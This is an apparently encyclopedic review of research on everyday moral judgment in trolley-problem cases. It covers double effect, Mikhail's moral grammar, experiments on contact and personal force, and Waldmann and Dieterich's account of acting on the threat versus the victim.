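# Rules, causal structure and intuition in everyday moral judgment

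## Rules, intuitions and folk theories in moral judgment

Moral judgment is deciding whether something a person did, or might do, is permissible, wrong or blameworthy. Adults do it daily, mostly without consulting any theory, and they often agree about cases that are new to them. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about why. Some think people apply general principles that most of them could not state, while others think people react to each case and look for reasons afterwards. Much of the evidence on both sides comes from a small set of imaginary accidents involving a runaway trolley, or tram.

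### Three trolley cases

In Switch, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Footbridge, the bystander stands on a bridge over the track next to a heavy man and can save the five only by pushing him in front of the trolley. His body will stop the trolley, and he will die. In the original story, by the philosopher Philippa Foot, the trolley's driver has to choose. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, gave the choice to a bystander and added the man on the bridge. She thought the bystander may turn the trolley, but everybody she asked about the man on the bridge said that pushing him would be impermissible.

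Most people judge the two cases differently even though the same numbers live and die in both, so they cannot be counting only lives. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, put versions of the two cases to visitors to a website and analysed only each person's first answer. Turning the train was called permissible by 89%, and pushing the man by 11%. Other samples show a smaller gap. *Small-scale utilitarianism* (2021), a study of a farming population in Nicaragua, gives the usual figures from earlier research as about four-fifths for Switch and about half for Footbridge. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed 70,000 responses and found the same order of acceptability in every country, but large differences between countries in how acceptable each sacrifice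 was. A theory of these judgments therefore has to explain why the order is consistent while the size of the gap varies a good deal.

The best-known explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic moral theology. It permits a lesser harm as a foreseen side effect of a good end, but forbids using harm as the means to that end. Fuller versions also require that the act not be wrong in itself, that the agent aim only at the good effect, and that the good outweigh the harm. In Switch, the one person's death does not help save the five, since the trolley would miss them even if the side track were empty. In Footbridge, the man's body stops the trolley.

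Thomson proposed a test for whether an agent's plan uses a person. Suppose the one person vanished just before the agent acted. If the agent could then no longer save the five, the plan depended on that person. She then described a third case, Loop, in which the side track curves back and rejoins the main line, so that the diverted trolley would come round and kill the five if the body of one heavy person did not stop it. Without him, the five would die, as in Footbridge. Yet Thomson thought the agent may turn the trolley in Loop, because an extra stretch of track could hardly make a major moral difference. She concluded that "using a person" cannot be what separates the cases. She proposed instead that an agent may redirect an existing threat from more people to fewer, provided that the means of redirecting it do not themselves infringe a right of the person it then hits. Shoving a man off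 a bridge infringes such a right even if he lands unhurt, whereas turning a trolley does not.

Ordinary people's judgments do not settle the matter for either side. Hauser and colleagues compared two looping-track cases in which the agent throws a switch. When the man's body stops the train, 56% of respondents approved. When a heavy object behind him stops it, so that his death is a side effect, 72% approved. The doctrine of double effect predicts a difference in this direction, and neither physical contact nor the redirecting of the train can explain it, because both are the same in the two cases. Still, a majority accepted the use of the man's body, which the doctrine, read as a prohibition, forbids.

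### Fast judgments can follow rules

A folk theory is a body of general assumptions, usually unstated, that lets ordinary people judge new cases systematically. People seem to have one for physical objects, since even those who have never studied mechanics expect a released cup to fall. If they also have one for morality, its rules could be explicit, meaning that people can state and consult them, or tacit. A tacit rule fits a person's judgments and, according to the theory that proposes it, produces them, though the person may be unable to state it. A moral intuition is a moral judgment that comes to mind without awareness of the steps that led to it.

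That definition leaves open whether there were any steps, and the study of language shows why this matters. English speakers know at once that in "He thinks John is clever" the word "he" cannot mean John, while in "John thinks he is clever" it can. Hardly any of them could explain the difference. The verdict nevertheless carries over to whatever names and verbs one substitutes, so something general must lie behind it. Being fast and unexplained is one property of a judgment and lacking structure is another, and all four combinations occur:

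| | Systematic: carries over to new cases | Unsystematic: tied to the particular item |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast, no reasons available** | Hearing that a sentence is ungrammatical | Disgust at a food that once made one ill |
| **Slow, reasons available** | Working out the tax due under a statute | Arguing for one painting over another, on grounds that change with every pair |

If people in an experiment answer within a second, or cannot defend their answer, their judgment belongs in the upper row, but the experiment does not show which column it belongs in.

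Some moral judgments are quick even though they draw on a lot of information. In *Moral Judgments*, a review of the field, Malle (2021) puts the time for a judgment of blame at roughly 1.6 seconds, although blame depends on who caused the outcome, whether they meant to, what their reasons were and whether they could have prevented it. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who holds that moral judgments originate in intuitions and that reasoning mostly follows, describes intuition as instant approval or disapproval. John Mikhail, who models moral judgment on grammar, objected that such a description does not specify how an event produces the intuition. Malle suggests using "intuitive" to describe how a judgment comes about, and checking separately whether each kind of judgment is intuitive. This seems the more useful way to use the word, because it leaves the structure of judgments to be determined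 from evidence.

### Four accounts of what lies behind a verdict

The candidates are easiest to compare on cases without a trolley, and Thomson discussed two. In one, lethal fumes are drifting towards a hospital room with five patients, and someone can deflect them into a room with one. In the other, which she took from Foot, doctors can save five patients by making a gas, but making it will release lethal fumes into the room of a patient they cannot move. Thomson judged deflecting the fumes permissible and making the gas impermissible.

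**Explicit rules.** On this account, people reach moral verdicts by reasoning from principles they can state. Lawrence Kohlberg, whose stage theory long dominated research on moral development, studied the justifications that children gave. In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) point out that this approach assumes the principles in a justification are the ones that produced the judgment. The account predicts that someone who says only the number of deaths matters will allow both acts in the hospital cases, and will change her verdicts if an argument persuades her to drop the rule.

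If people follow tacit rules, their verdicts are just as systematic, but asking them for their principles is a poor way to discover those rules. The account's predictions depend entirely on which rule the theorist proposes. Double effect treats the two hospital cases alike, since the single patient's death is a side effect in each. A tacit version of Thomson's principle distinguishes them, because only the deflected fumes were already a threat to someone.

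People may make moral judgments by building a causal model of a situation and then evaluating it. A causal model represents which events bring about which others, and what changes if someone intervenes. Readers have to build one just to follow the story. The specifically moral part could then be small, perhaps a comparison of the harm that occurs with the act and without it, and need not include any principle about means and side effects. On this account, verdicts should shift with causal details that the usual moral rules do not mention, such as whether the fumes would have reached the single patient anyway. Two stories with the same causal model and the same harms should receive the same verdict, even if their other details differ.

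People may judge a new case by its resemblance to cases they remember, or by feelings they have learned to associate with such acts. Pushing a man resembles assault, which children see adults punish, whereas diverting a trolley resembles little that anyone has experienced. Malle allows that some prohibitions may be intuitive in that certain actions feel aversive, and impermissible, because of a long history of reinforcement. If so, people should react most strongly to harms that resemble familiar wrongs, and less strongly as the method becomes stranger, even if the causal structure stays the same. This account could also explain why people judge the hospital cases differently, since doctors who poison a patient are more familiar wrongdoers than people who deflect a cloud of gas.

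### Testing for structure

Thomson described a variant of Footbridge in which the man is leaning on a low handrail and the bystander needs only to wobble it to make him fall. She thought this no less wrong than shoving him. If a learned aversion to shoving explained her judgment, wobbling the handrail should have seemed less wrong. To test this explanation, researchers need pairs of cases that differ in only one feature. Switch and Footbridge are unsuitable because, as Hauser and colleagues note, they differ in whether the agent uses the victim as a means, whether he touches the victim, and whether he creates a new threat or redirects an existing one.

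Cushman and colleagues built 18 better-matched pairs and had 332 people rate the cases from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). In one case Frank pushes a man off a footbridge into the path of a boxcar. Evan instead pulls a lever that drops the man into its path, so his case differs from Frank's only in the lack of contact. Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops a man in front of it there. Respondents rated Evan's act 1.07 points more permissible than Frank's, and Dennis's 0.50 points more permissible than Evan's. Both features mattered, and in this set contact mattered about twice as much as the distinction between means and side effect. These results make it hard to explain Footbridge by either double effect or contact alone.

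Another test of whether a rule produced the boxcar verdicts is whether the same difference appears in stories with unfamiliar content. Cushman and colleagues compared means with side effects in six pairs, including ones about a speedboat, a fire, a chemical and a shark, and found a significant difference in the predicted direction in all six. Over the whole study, which also compared actions with omissions, 17 of the 18 pairs came out as predicted, and the exception was a contact pair. The size of the difference between means and side effects varied widely, from 0.24 to 1.12 points. A bare rule predicts which of two acts people will judge worse but not how much worse, so the spread suggests that something in the content of each story also contributes.

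A judgment that depends on structure should also stay the same when a case is reworded without changing its causes, intentions or outcomes. Still, any measured judgment seems to depend partly on how the question is worded. In formal logics of obligation, "permissible" and "not forbidden" are equivalent, but Malle notes that ordinary respondents do not treat them that way.

Defenders of tacit rules explain such irregularities with a distinction from linguistics. Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of her language, from performance, her use of it on a given occasion, which limits of memory and attention, or tiredness, can disrupt. Likewise, a respondent who approves of Loop on Monday and condemns it on Friday might have a stable rule but apply it unreliably. This reply is legitimate only if the theorist can specify what interferes and when. Linguists can do this for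 sentences with several clauses nested inside one another, which most readers cannot follow but which become easier with pencil and paper. Without something comparable for moral judgment, a theorist could dismiss every inconvenient answer as a performance error. Hauser and colleagues took one modest precaution of this kind when they excluded the 2.7% of participants who, in a control case, accepted a death that the agent could have avoided without sacrificing anything. They also limited their claims to what people judge permissible, rather than what people would do in a real situation.

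### Why a good fit is not enough

A rule could pass all these tests without being represented anywhere in people's minds, just as a falling stone fits an equation without representing it. Cushman and colleagues use "principle" to mean a single factor that consistently changes judgments when it varies, and they make no assumption about the mechanism behind people's sensitivity to it. Hauser and colleagues go further when they infer from the 16-point gap between their looping-track cases that people, as a group, "make use of" double effect. But a general reluctance to plan a harm, learned through years of being told off for hurting others on purpose, could produce the same gap without any rule.

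Greene (2018), in *Can We Understand Moral Thinking without Understanding Thinking?*, describes distinctions of this sort as hints about the underlying mechanisms, rather than descriptions of them. He also observes that the brain combines the words of a trolley story into a precise representation, in which the trolley is heading for the five people and the man is on the bridge, rather than just activating a "semantic stew" of trolleys and footbridges. It even fills in unstated facts, such as that a man who is pushed will drop quickly rather than float down like a feather. All four accounts need some representation of this kind, if only for working out what the new case resembles. Evidence that people represent causes and intentions therefore does not favour moral rules in particular, because people may represent these things in order to understand the story and then add only a very simple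 evaluation. Conway (2023), in *Moral Judgment*, warns more generally that researchers confuse philosophical theories with people's decisions about dilemmas, and those decisions with the processes that lead to them.

A case on which the rival accounts disagree would help to decide between them. Switch and Footbridge are of little use because double effect, Thomson's principle and a simple dislike of pushing people all give the usual answers. Loop is more informative because double effect forbids turning the trolley and Thomson's principle permits it. But Hauser and colleagues found that people were divided on Loop, which could mean either that two groups follow different rules or that most people are drawn to both answers.

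### Permissible, blameworthy and right

Researchers have asked participants whether an act is permissible, whether it is wrong and how much blame the agent deserves, and have often treated the answers as interchangeable. Malle describes an experiment in which 65% of participants said that diverting the trolley in a version of Switch was permissible. Other participants were told what the agent had decided and asked whether the decision was wrong. If "wrong" meant "not permissible", about 35% should have condemned diverting the trolley, but 49% did. Some other studies found little difference between the wordings, so it is unclear how much the two judgments generally differ.

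The case for keeping blame separate is stronger. Permissibility is typically a question about an intentional act that the agent has not yet performed. Blame falls on a person, depends more on the outcome, and can be severe for an accident that the person should have prevented. People heavily blame a careless driver who kills a pedestrian, even though the driver did not choose to harm anyone. Double effect concerns which acts are permissible, so an experiment that measures blame is a weak test of it.

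A rule that accurately describes people's moral verdicts can still be a poor guide to conduct, because the verdicts may be wrong. In the encyclopedia article *Morality*, Barrett (2026) distinguishes a normative sense of the word, which refers to what is actually good or bad, from a descriptive sense, which refers to what people consider good or bad. Thomson used her cases to ask what a bystander may do, whereas psychologists use them to ask what people think a bystander may do. Physical contact is a clear example of the difference. Cushman and colleagues' participants judged harm by contact to be worse than the same harm without it and could usually name contact as the difference, but many were unwilling to defend it as a moral reason.

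## Double effect and the moral grammar hypothesis

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls compared a person's sense of justice with a native speaker's sense of grammar. Speakers can tell well-formed sentences from ill-formed ones, and linguists try to write down principles that make the same distinctions. Those principles are far more intricate than the rules taught in school. Rawls suspected that describing the sense of justice would also require principles that go well beyond the maxims people quote to defend their moral judgments. A theorist would start from considered judgments, which people make calmly and without a stake in the outcome, and look for principles that imply them.

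The legal scholar John Mikhail made a research programme out of Rawls's comparison between moral theory and linguistics, which Rawls had offered as a remark about method. Demont, in *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions*, says the programme aims to explain moral and legal intuitions along the lines of Chomsky's linguistics, and thinks the project would be interesting even if Rawls had not inspired it. Mikhail (2011), in *Moral Grammar and Intuitive Jurisprudence*, begins with Kant's reply to a critic who said his ethics contained only a new formula, not a new principle. Kant asked who would want to invent a principle of morality, as if nobody before him had known what duty was. Mikhail likewise tries to write down rules that people already use.

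### From a story to an act tree

Trolley stories leave out much of the information needed to apply double effect. In the version of Switch that Hauser and colleagues used, a passenger named Denise can turn the train, "killing the one", or let the five die. Readers must infer that the death of the person on the side track would be a side effect, and that this person has not agreed to die. Mikhail's model lists the steps in these inferences.

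A reader first picks out the events and puts them in order of time. She then works out what causes what, so that "killing the one" becomes a chain in which Denise's action makes the train hit a person and the impact kills him. Next she counts a death as bad and the prevention of a death as good. Unless the story suggests otherwise, she assumes that Denise's end is the good outcome and that Denise would avoid the bad one if she could. Any event needed to bring about that end is a means, and anything else Denise causes is a side effect. Finally, the reader checks whether anyone suffers bodily contact without consenting to it. Mikhail calls these steps conversion rules because they convert a description in ordinary words into one that a moral rule can apply to.

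The result is an act tree. Its trunk runs from the agent's bodily movement through the means to the end, and side effects branch off it. The table gives the trees for Switch, Footbridge and the two looping-track cases.

| Case | Trunk, in order of time | Branch | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Agent moves lever → trolley turns → five live | Trolley hits one person → he dies | On the branch |
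| Footbridge | Agent shoves man → man falls → trolley hits him → trolley stops → five live | Man dies | On the trunk |
| Loop | Agent moves lever → trolley turns → trolley hits man → trolley slows → five live | Man dies | On the trunk |
| Loop with a heavy object | Agent moves lever → trolley turns → trolley hits object → trolley slows → five live | Trolley hits man standing in front of the object → he dies | On the branch |

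Battery is the legal name for harmful or offensive contact with another person's body. *Any Animal Whatever* (Mikhail, 2013) takes its definition from an American digest of the law of civil wrongs. Harmful battery requires an act, an intention to bring about a harmful or offensive contact, and a harmful contact that results directly or indirectly. Consent and privilege, such as the right to defend oneself, serve as defences. A bystander who lets the trolley run has not battered the five, because he has not acted. If he pulls the lever, the trolley's impact counts as contact even though he touches only the lever, because the contact may be indirect. Mikhail earlier defined battery as unpermitted and unprivileged contact, but came to think this incomplete because it mentioned neither harm nor the need for an act.

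The model adds two legal rules to the tree, a prohibition of intentional battery and the doctrine of double effect. *Universal moral grammar* (Mikhail, 2007) explains trolley verdicts by crediting people with tacit knowledge of both. *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017) quotes Mikhail's full version of the doctrine. Under it, an otherwise prohibited act may be permissible if the agent does not directly intend the act itself, the agent aims only at the good effects, the good effects outweigh the bad, and there is no morally better alternative. Denise meets all of these conditions. If the train could also have gone down an empty third track, she would fail the last one. The man who pushes in Footbridge fails the first, because the battery is part of his plan.

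Mikhail avoids an old difficulty with double effect by looking for battery, rather than death, on the trunk of the tree. Someone who pushes the man can truthfully say that he needs the man only to block the track, not to die, and that he would be delighted if the man survived. If that made the death a side effect in the relevant sense, the doctrine would permit almost any killing. In Mikhail's tree the death in Footbridge is a side effect, but the collision is on the trunk and is enough for battery.

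The two looping-track cases also show why readers need to know what caused what, as well as the order of events. When the man stands in front of the heavy object, the trolley hits him before it hits the object, which saves the five. The harm therefore comes before the rescue in both cases, and readers have to ask whether the trolley would still slow down without the man there to tell the cases apart.

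### The argument for a moral grammar

Mikhail's general argument for tacit rules does not depend on trolley cases. People can evaluate an open-ended variety of actions, including many that nobody has described to them before. Their verdicts on new cases are fairly stable and predictable, so they are not guessing. Yet each person has met only a finite number of cases and can remember only so much, so no stored list of verdicts could cover the new ones. Mikhail concludes that the mind must contain a limited stock of concepts and rules that produces verdicts on unlimited cases. *Universal moral grammar* uses its title as the name for a complex and "possibly domain-specific" set of rules, concepts and principles. Whether any of it is innate is a separate question, on which Mikhail argues from how little moral instruction children receive.

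David Hume made much the same argument in 1739. He wrote that our duties are practically countless, so it would be absurd to suppose a separate original instinct for each, and a few general principles must underlie them.

People clearly judge new cases, and groups do so predictably, though it is less clear that individuals do. The weak step is the inference from these claims to a moral grammar. An experienced wine taster can rate any number of new wines, but few people would conclude that she has a grammar of wine. The argument rules out a bare list of remembered verdicts, but a person could also judge unlimited new cases by their resemblance to a few remembered ones.

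Mikhail's best reply is that things resemble each other only in some respect. Pushing a man off a bridge looks like a punch only to someone who has already recognised it as one person deliberately causing harmful contact with another. He directs this point at the early brain-imaging studies by Joshua Greene and colleagues, which divided dilemmas into "personal" and "impersonal" and found more activity in regions associated with emotion during the personal ones. By Mikhail's count, 22 of the 25 personal dilemmas describe battery or homicide, two describe rape or sexual battery, and one describes a negligent failure to rescue. Only five of the 19 impersonal dilemmas are batteries, just one of them purposeful, and the others include tax evasion and insider trading. Violent crimes are bound to be more upsetting than tax evasion. In his view, the emotion follows from an unconscious appraisal of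 the act as a violent crime, and it is this appraisal that explains the moral judgment.

Every account of these verdicts has to allow that some appraisal comes first, but that appraisal could be as simple as "he is hurting him on purpose". Showing that people use double effect requires evidence that their verdicts depend on whether the harm is on the trunk of the tree (a means) or on a branch (a side effect) when everything else stays the same.

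### The web experiment

Mikhail, Marc Hauser and other researchers set out to collect that evidence on a much larger scale than before. About 5,000 people from 120 countries visited their website between September 2003 and January 2004. Each read three dilemmas and one control story from a pool of 19, answered yes or no to whether the act in each was morally permissible, and then wrote short justifications for two of their answers. The researchers' paper analyses four of the dilemmas, one for each row of the table above.

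Switch was permitted by 89% of people and Footbridge by 11%. In the looping-track cases, 56% permitted the action when the man's body slowed the train and 72% when the object behind him did. With 2,646 people in the first comparison and 2,612 in the second, neither difference is likely to be due to chance, but the first is much larger. On a common scale of effect size, where 0.1 is small and 0.5 is large, the first is 0.78 and the second is 0.17. Only the second pair isolates the distinction between means and side effect, which suggests that double effect accounts for a modest part of the contrast between Switch and Footbridge. Even that pair is not perfectly matched, because in the story where the body stops the train, participants are told that there is a heavy object on the side track and then that "the heavy object is a man", which might make using him sound callous whatever the causal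 structure.

The researchers then looked for any group that lacked the pattern, dividing the sample by nationality, ethnicity, religion, education, age, gender and exposure to moral philosophy. Switch was more acceptable than Footbridge in all 36 groups that were large enough to test, and the looping-track difference appeared in all 16 groups large enough for that comparison. Respondents who had studied moral philosophy judged the first pair almost exactly as the others did, which is good evidence against the idea that people learn the distinction in ethics classes. The results are weaker evidence that the pattern is universal, because everyone in the sample read English, and 2,218 of the 2,646 people in the first comparison were from the United States, compared with 31 from Brazil and 24 from India.

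Of the people who judged both looping-track cases in one session, only 5.8% gave them different verdicts. The figure was 5.6% among Catholics, whose church developed the doctrine, and 7.2% among atheists. Hauser and colleagues attributed the low rate to the similarity of the two texts, which they thought led people to repeat their first answer. That may be right, but it fits poorly with the comparison to grammar, because putting "He thinks John is clever" beside "John thinks he is clever" makes the contrast between them easier to hear.

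To find more people who drew the distinction, the researchers wrote to respondents who had seen only one of the two cases and had answered it as double effect predicts. After an average of 20 weeks, 207 people judged the other case, and 33% of them forbade using the man's body but permitted the side effect. This figure does not estimate the share in the population, because the researchers chose people whose first answer already fitted double effect, and even in this group two-thirds did not distinguish the cases.

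Few respondents could justify judging the two cases in a pair differently. The coders used a generous standard, counting a justification as sufficient if it named any factual difference between the two stories and gave that as the reason. They read the answers of 597 people who had permitted Switch and forbidden Footbridge, and set aside 267 that were blank or relied on added assumptions, for example that a body could not stop a train. Of the remaining 330 answers, 30% were sufficient, with a rate of 41% among people who had read moral philosophy and 27% among the others. Insufficient answers typically cited the number of lives saved in Switch and the wrongness of killing in Footbridge, without explaining why the number did not matter in Footbridge or why the killing did not matter in Switch. For the looping-track pair, only 23 justifications were clear enough to use, and three of them were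 sufficient.

These figures are strong evidence against the view that people reach such verdicts by applying principles they can state. They are weaker evidence for tacit rules than the paper implies, since people who had no rule would also fail to state one. The coders discarded nearly half of the first set of answers and about two-thirds of the second, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

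In 2012 the US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research, found that Hauser had fabricated and falsified data in experiments with monkeys. The findings do not cover the web study, but they are a reason to ask whether its results replicate. Other laboratories have found the gap between Switch and Footbridge many times, and Awad and colleagues found the same order in all 42 countries they compared. The looping-track result has replicated less consistently. In the figures that Feltz and May collected, Mikhail had earlier found 48% against 62%, close to the web result. But Aaron Zimmerman later found 89% approval for both cases, May found 77% for both, and Waldmann and Dieterich, whose theory the next section covers, also failed to find the effect.

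### Contact and personal force

Feltz and May combined 101 studies with 24,058 participants to estimate the size of the effect. In each study, participants judged what an agent ought to do, rather than how much blame the agent deserved, in cases where harm was either a means or a side effect. Feltz and May also requested unpublished data, because journals are more likely to publish positive results. Overall, people judged harm as a means more severely. The difference averaged roughly 0.57 standard deviations when the same participants rated both kinds of case, and 0.87 when different participants rated them.

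The two averages were much higher in studies where the agent in the means case touched the victim, for example by pushing him. They were 0.71 and 0.99 with contact, and 0.24 and 0.41 without it. Among the no-contact studies with yes-or-no answers, the odds of approval were about 2.2 times as high for a side effect as for a means. All three no-contact effects differ from zero, though one only just, with a confidence interval that starts at 0.02. A study of ordinary size would often miss an effect this small, and Feltz and May think this is why some replications failed.

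The larger gap in the contact studies could be two separate effects added together, so it does not show that touching a victim makes people care more about whether the agent is using him. Feltz and May classed a study as involving contact if there was contact in the means case but not in the side-effect case. Those studies therefore changed two things at once, as Switch and Footbridge do. Telling the two possibilities apart requires varying contact and means independently.

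*Pushing moral buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009) first varied how the man leaves the footbridge while keeping him as the means in every version. When the agent pushed him, 31% found the act acceptable, whether the agent used his hands or used a pole without touching him. When a switch opened a trapdoor under the man, approval rose to 59% if the switch was on the bridge beside him and 61% if it was far away. So neither touching nor closeness made a difference. Approval was lower when the agent used what the researchers call personal force, meaning that he moved the victim with his own muscles.

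The battery rule does not easily explain these results. In all four versions, the same chain of means runs through the man's body, and the law counts indirect contact as battery, so all four involve battery as a means. Yet approval nearly doubles when a trapdoor replaces the push. Mikhail could correctly answer that the push is a separate battery from the collision. But then the number or kind of batteries affects the verdict, and his rule as stated mentions neither.

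Further experiments in the same paper varied personal force and the use of the victim separately. In one story, the agent can reach a switch in time only by running across a narrow footbridge, and he knows he will knock a man off it on the way. The man's fall is a foreseen side effect, and people minded it much less than pushing him off to stop the trolley. Force mattered mainly when the agent was using or deliberately moving the victim, and using the victim mattered mainly when there was force, so the two factors had a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Feltz and May's list of results includes two comparisons from this paper, one with contact (0.58) and one without (−0.02).

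Greene concludes that people react to something like a prototype of violence that combines acting, using force and aiming at the victim, none of which is a criterion on its own. Feltz and May doubt that this explains everything, because people still judge harm as a means slightly worse than harm as a side effect when no violence is involved. If spilled bleach is running towards five rare books, many people find it more acceptable to divert the bleach, knowing that it will ruin someone else's book, than to use that book as a barrier. Contact might also just help people notice that a victim is being used, just as having one's eyes open helps one notice that an object is red. But defenders of double effect have not usually thought that people need help to notice their distinction.

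The average may also combine two different groups of people. Feltz and May point out that if half of a sample drew a distinction of a full standard deviation and the other half drew none, the average would be about 0.5. In the follow-up to the web study, a third of a selected group judged the looping-track cases differently, which would fit this explanation. Researchers could easily test it by giving the same people many well-matched pairs of cases. The result matters a good deal to Mikhail's programme, because a rule that only half the population follows would be more like a dialect than a universal grammar.

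### How far morality resembles language

Some critics reject the comparison with language altogether. In *Against the Linguistic Analogy*, Martin argues that the idea of a universal moral grammar, modelled on theories of innate linguistic knowledge, is deeply flawed. Other objections are more specific, and some threaten the act-tree model more than others.

One difference between grammatical and moral judgments is their purpose. When a speaker hears an ungrammatical string of words, her mind tries and fails to build a sentence, and her sense that something is off is a by-product of that failure. A reader who condemns the push in Footbridge has fully understood the act, and the purpose of her judgment is to reach a verdict. Mikhail accepts part of this, having written that recognising grammatical sentences is less central to everyday life than recognising permissible conduct. The difference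 does little harm to his model, because a set of rules can exist in order to produce verdicts, as a tax code does.

The second objection is to the argument for moral grammar itself. English has unlimited sentences because grammatical rules combine phrases into larger phrases of the same kind. The variety of human actions comes instead from people's capacity to plan, imagine and describe them, and moral rules only sort the results. Mikhail has conceded in later work that morality, apart from the systems people use to represent actions, may not be an infinite combinatorial system as language is. A weaker claim still holds, which is that people must reduce actions to a small set of categories, such as cause, intention, harm and consent, to judge an unlimited number of them with limited means. The conversion rules do this. They are less like syntax than like the part of hearing that sorts an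 endless variety of sounds into a few dozen speech sounds.

Moral verdicts also seem more open to persuasion than grammatical ones. People sometimes change their minds about euthanasia or eating meat, but no argument will convince an English speaker that "he" can mean John in "He thinks John is clever". Mikhail can attribute such changes to conscious reasoning on top of the tacit system. That reply is fair as long as the intuition persists after the person has changed her mind, as it does for people who accept that they should push the man but still feel that they should not.

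*Universal moral grammar* focuses on what the psychologist David Marr called the computational level, which specifies the problem a mind solves but not how the brain solves it. The failure to find act trees in the brain therefore doesn't count against the model, and quite different mechanisms could satisfy it. Greene proposes one in his book *Moral Tribes* (2013), using Mikhail's tree. An automatic alarm checks the trunk of an action plan, the steps that lead to the goal, for harm. It cannot follow the branches, which are side effects, because it would have to keep its place on the trunk while exploring them endlessly. On this proposal, people find harmful side effects more acceptable because the alarm misses them, and philosophers have mistaken this limitation for a moral principle, double effect. Even this alarm needs a general concept of harm, since harm takes endless forms that share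 no simple visual cue. To that extent, Greene's mechanism depends on the kind of appraisal that Mikhail says must come first.

The remaining disagreement is over how much of the system is specifically moral. Cushman and Greene (2011) propose that people construct general moral principles from their intuitive responses to particular cases, and that those responses depend on capacities not specific to morality, such as judging who caused an outcome and whether they meant to. On this view, the principles look complicated and slightly odd because ordinary judgments of cause and intention are too. Some of the studies that Feltz and May cite support this view, finding that people regard harm used as a means as more intentional than harm that is a side effect. Someone who simply disapproved of intentional harm would then judge the looping-track cases differently from one another without having any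 rule about means and ends.

Mikhail's own model allows for this possibility, because its only specifically moral parts are the valuing of outcomes, the ban on battery and the conditions of double effect. A theorist could therefore keep the act tree, drop the two legal rules, and try to predict the verdicts from causes, intentions and a general dislike of harm.

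## Acting on the threat or on the victim

An alternative to the two legal rules is to look at what the person in the story acts on. In Switch, the bystander turns the trolley that threatens to kill, while in Footbridge he moves a man who was in no danger until then. Waldmann and Dieterich (2007), in *Throwing a Bomb on a Person*, proposed that this explains much of the difference in how people judge such cases.

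They called the two kinds of act agent interventions and patient interventions. The terms come from a theory of how language describes forces. Here, the agent is the source of a harm and the patient is whoever receives it. The trolley is therefore the agent and the bystander is not, which is confusing, so "threat interventions" and "victim interventions" are better names.

### Where attention goes

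The explanation starts from the general idea that people work out what an act does by comparing what happens with it and without it. If the comparison includes everyone, it cannot distinguish Switch from Footbridge, because in both cases one person dies if the bystander acts and five die if he does not. Waldmann and Dieterich suggested that people compare only what happens with whatever the bystander acts on, which is the trolley in Switch and the man in Footbridge. The trolley will kill one person instead of five if he turns it, which favours turning it. The man will die instead of living if he pushes him, which counts against pushing him, and the five on the track are left out of the comparison.

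Waldmann and Dieterich called this narrowing "intervention myopia". People who judge Footbridge know that five others will die, but on this account they give those deaths less weight because the deaths lie in the background of the comparison. Waldmann and Dieterich also remarked that a victim intervention moves a person to his death without his consent, against the values of most societies. That is a different sort of explanation, and not an obviously good one, since the person on the side track does not consent either.

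The proposal assumes much less than Mikhail's act tree with its legal rules. It requires a reader to know what acts on what and to think fewer deaths are better than more. It does not refer to battery, means or side effects. If it predicts the verdicts as well as double effect does, there is less reason to think people have tacit knowledge of double effect.

### Four stories in two versions

Waldmann and Dieterich wrote four stories, each with a threat version and a victim version. The same number of people came to harm in both versions.

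| Story | Acting on the threat | Acting on a victim | Harmed with the act | Harmed without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Redirect the train to a side track where a bus is standing | Use a truck to push cars, which push that bus in front of the train | 2 | 10 |
| Bomb | Throw the bomb onto a patio where one guest is | Throw one guest onto the bomb | 1 | 9 |
| Virus | Redirect the virus through the ventilation into one patient's room | Take one patient's bone marrow, which leaves that patient paralysed | 1 | 4 |
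| Torpedo | Destroy the torpedo by remote control, which sinks a nearby submarine | Order soldiers to move their boat so that the torpedo hits it | 3 | 6 |

Of 64 students at the University of Göttingen, 56 completed the questionnaire. Each student read only one version of the stories. In pilot work, people who saw both versions noticed the similarity and carried their verdict from one to the other. Hauser and colleagues suspected something similar of their own respondents. The students rated whether the person in the story should act, from 1 (definitely not) to 6 (definitely yes).

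In every story the students tended to recommend acting on the threat and to advise against acting on the victim. The overall difference was 1.71 standard deviations, about twice the average that Feltz and May found between means and side effects when different participants rated the two kinds of case. The difference is this large partly because each student's ratings were averaged over several stories, which removes much of the noise. Still, the direction was the same in four quite different settings, as one would expect if something general lies behind the verdicts.

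Some of the pairs differ in more than the thing acted on. Changing the airflow in a hospital is a different kind of act from performing an operation that paralyses someone. Waldmann and Dieterich themselves pointed out that a person who throws a guest onto a bomb is close to the victim, but is further away when the victim is a guest on the patio. The two versions of the train story are the best matched, because the person acts through machinery in both.

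A bigger difficulty is that the victim versions also use people as means. The bus stops the train, and the guest's body shields the others from the bomb. In the threat versions, the harm is a side effect. So the doctrine of double effect predicts the whole pattern just as well.

### The looped track again

The second experiment used a variant of Loop to separate the two explanations. It kept the train story, with ten passengers in a bus on the main track and two in a bus elsewhere. Each of 123 Göttingen students read one of three versions. In the first, an employee could redirect the train to an ordinary side track, where it would hit the smaller bus. In the second, the side track looped back to the main track, and students read that the train would go on to hit the ten if the smaller bus were not there to stop it. In the third, the employee could use the truck and the row of cars to push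 the smaller bus into the train's path. Each version included a drawing of the layout.

Under double effect, the loop case belongs with the truck case, because both involve using the two passengers as a means, whereas under intervention myopia it belongs with the ordinary side-track case, because in both the employee acts on the train. The mean ratings were 4.85 for the side track, 4.74 for the loop and 3.73 for the truck. The side-track and loop ratings did not differ significantly, while the truck rating was about 0.8 of a standard deviation below each of them.

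Even the truck's rating is slightly above the midpoint of the scale, so these students did not condemn intervening on the victim as those in the first experiment had. They also disagreed about it more than about the other two. The experiment shows that people are less willing to act on a victim, but not that they think it is forbidden.

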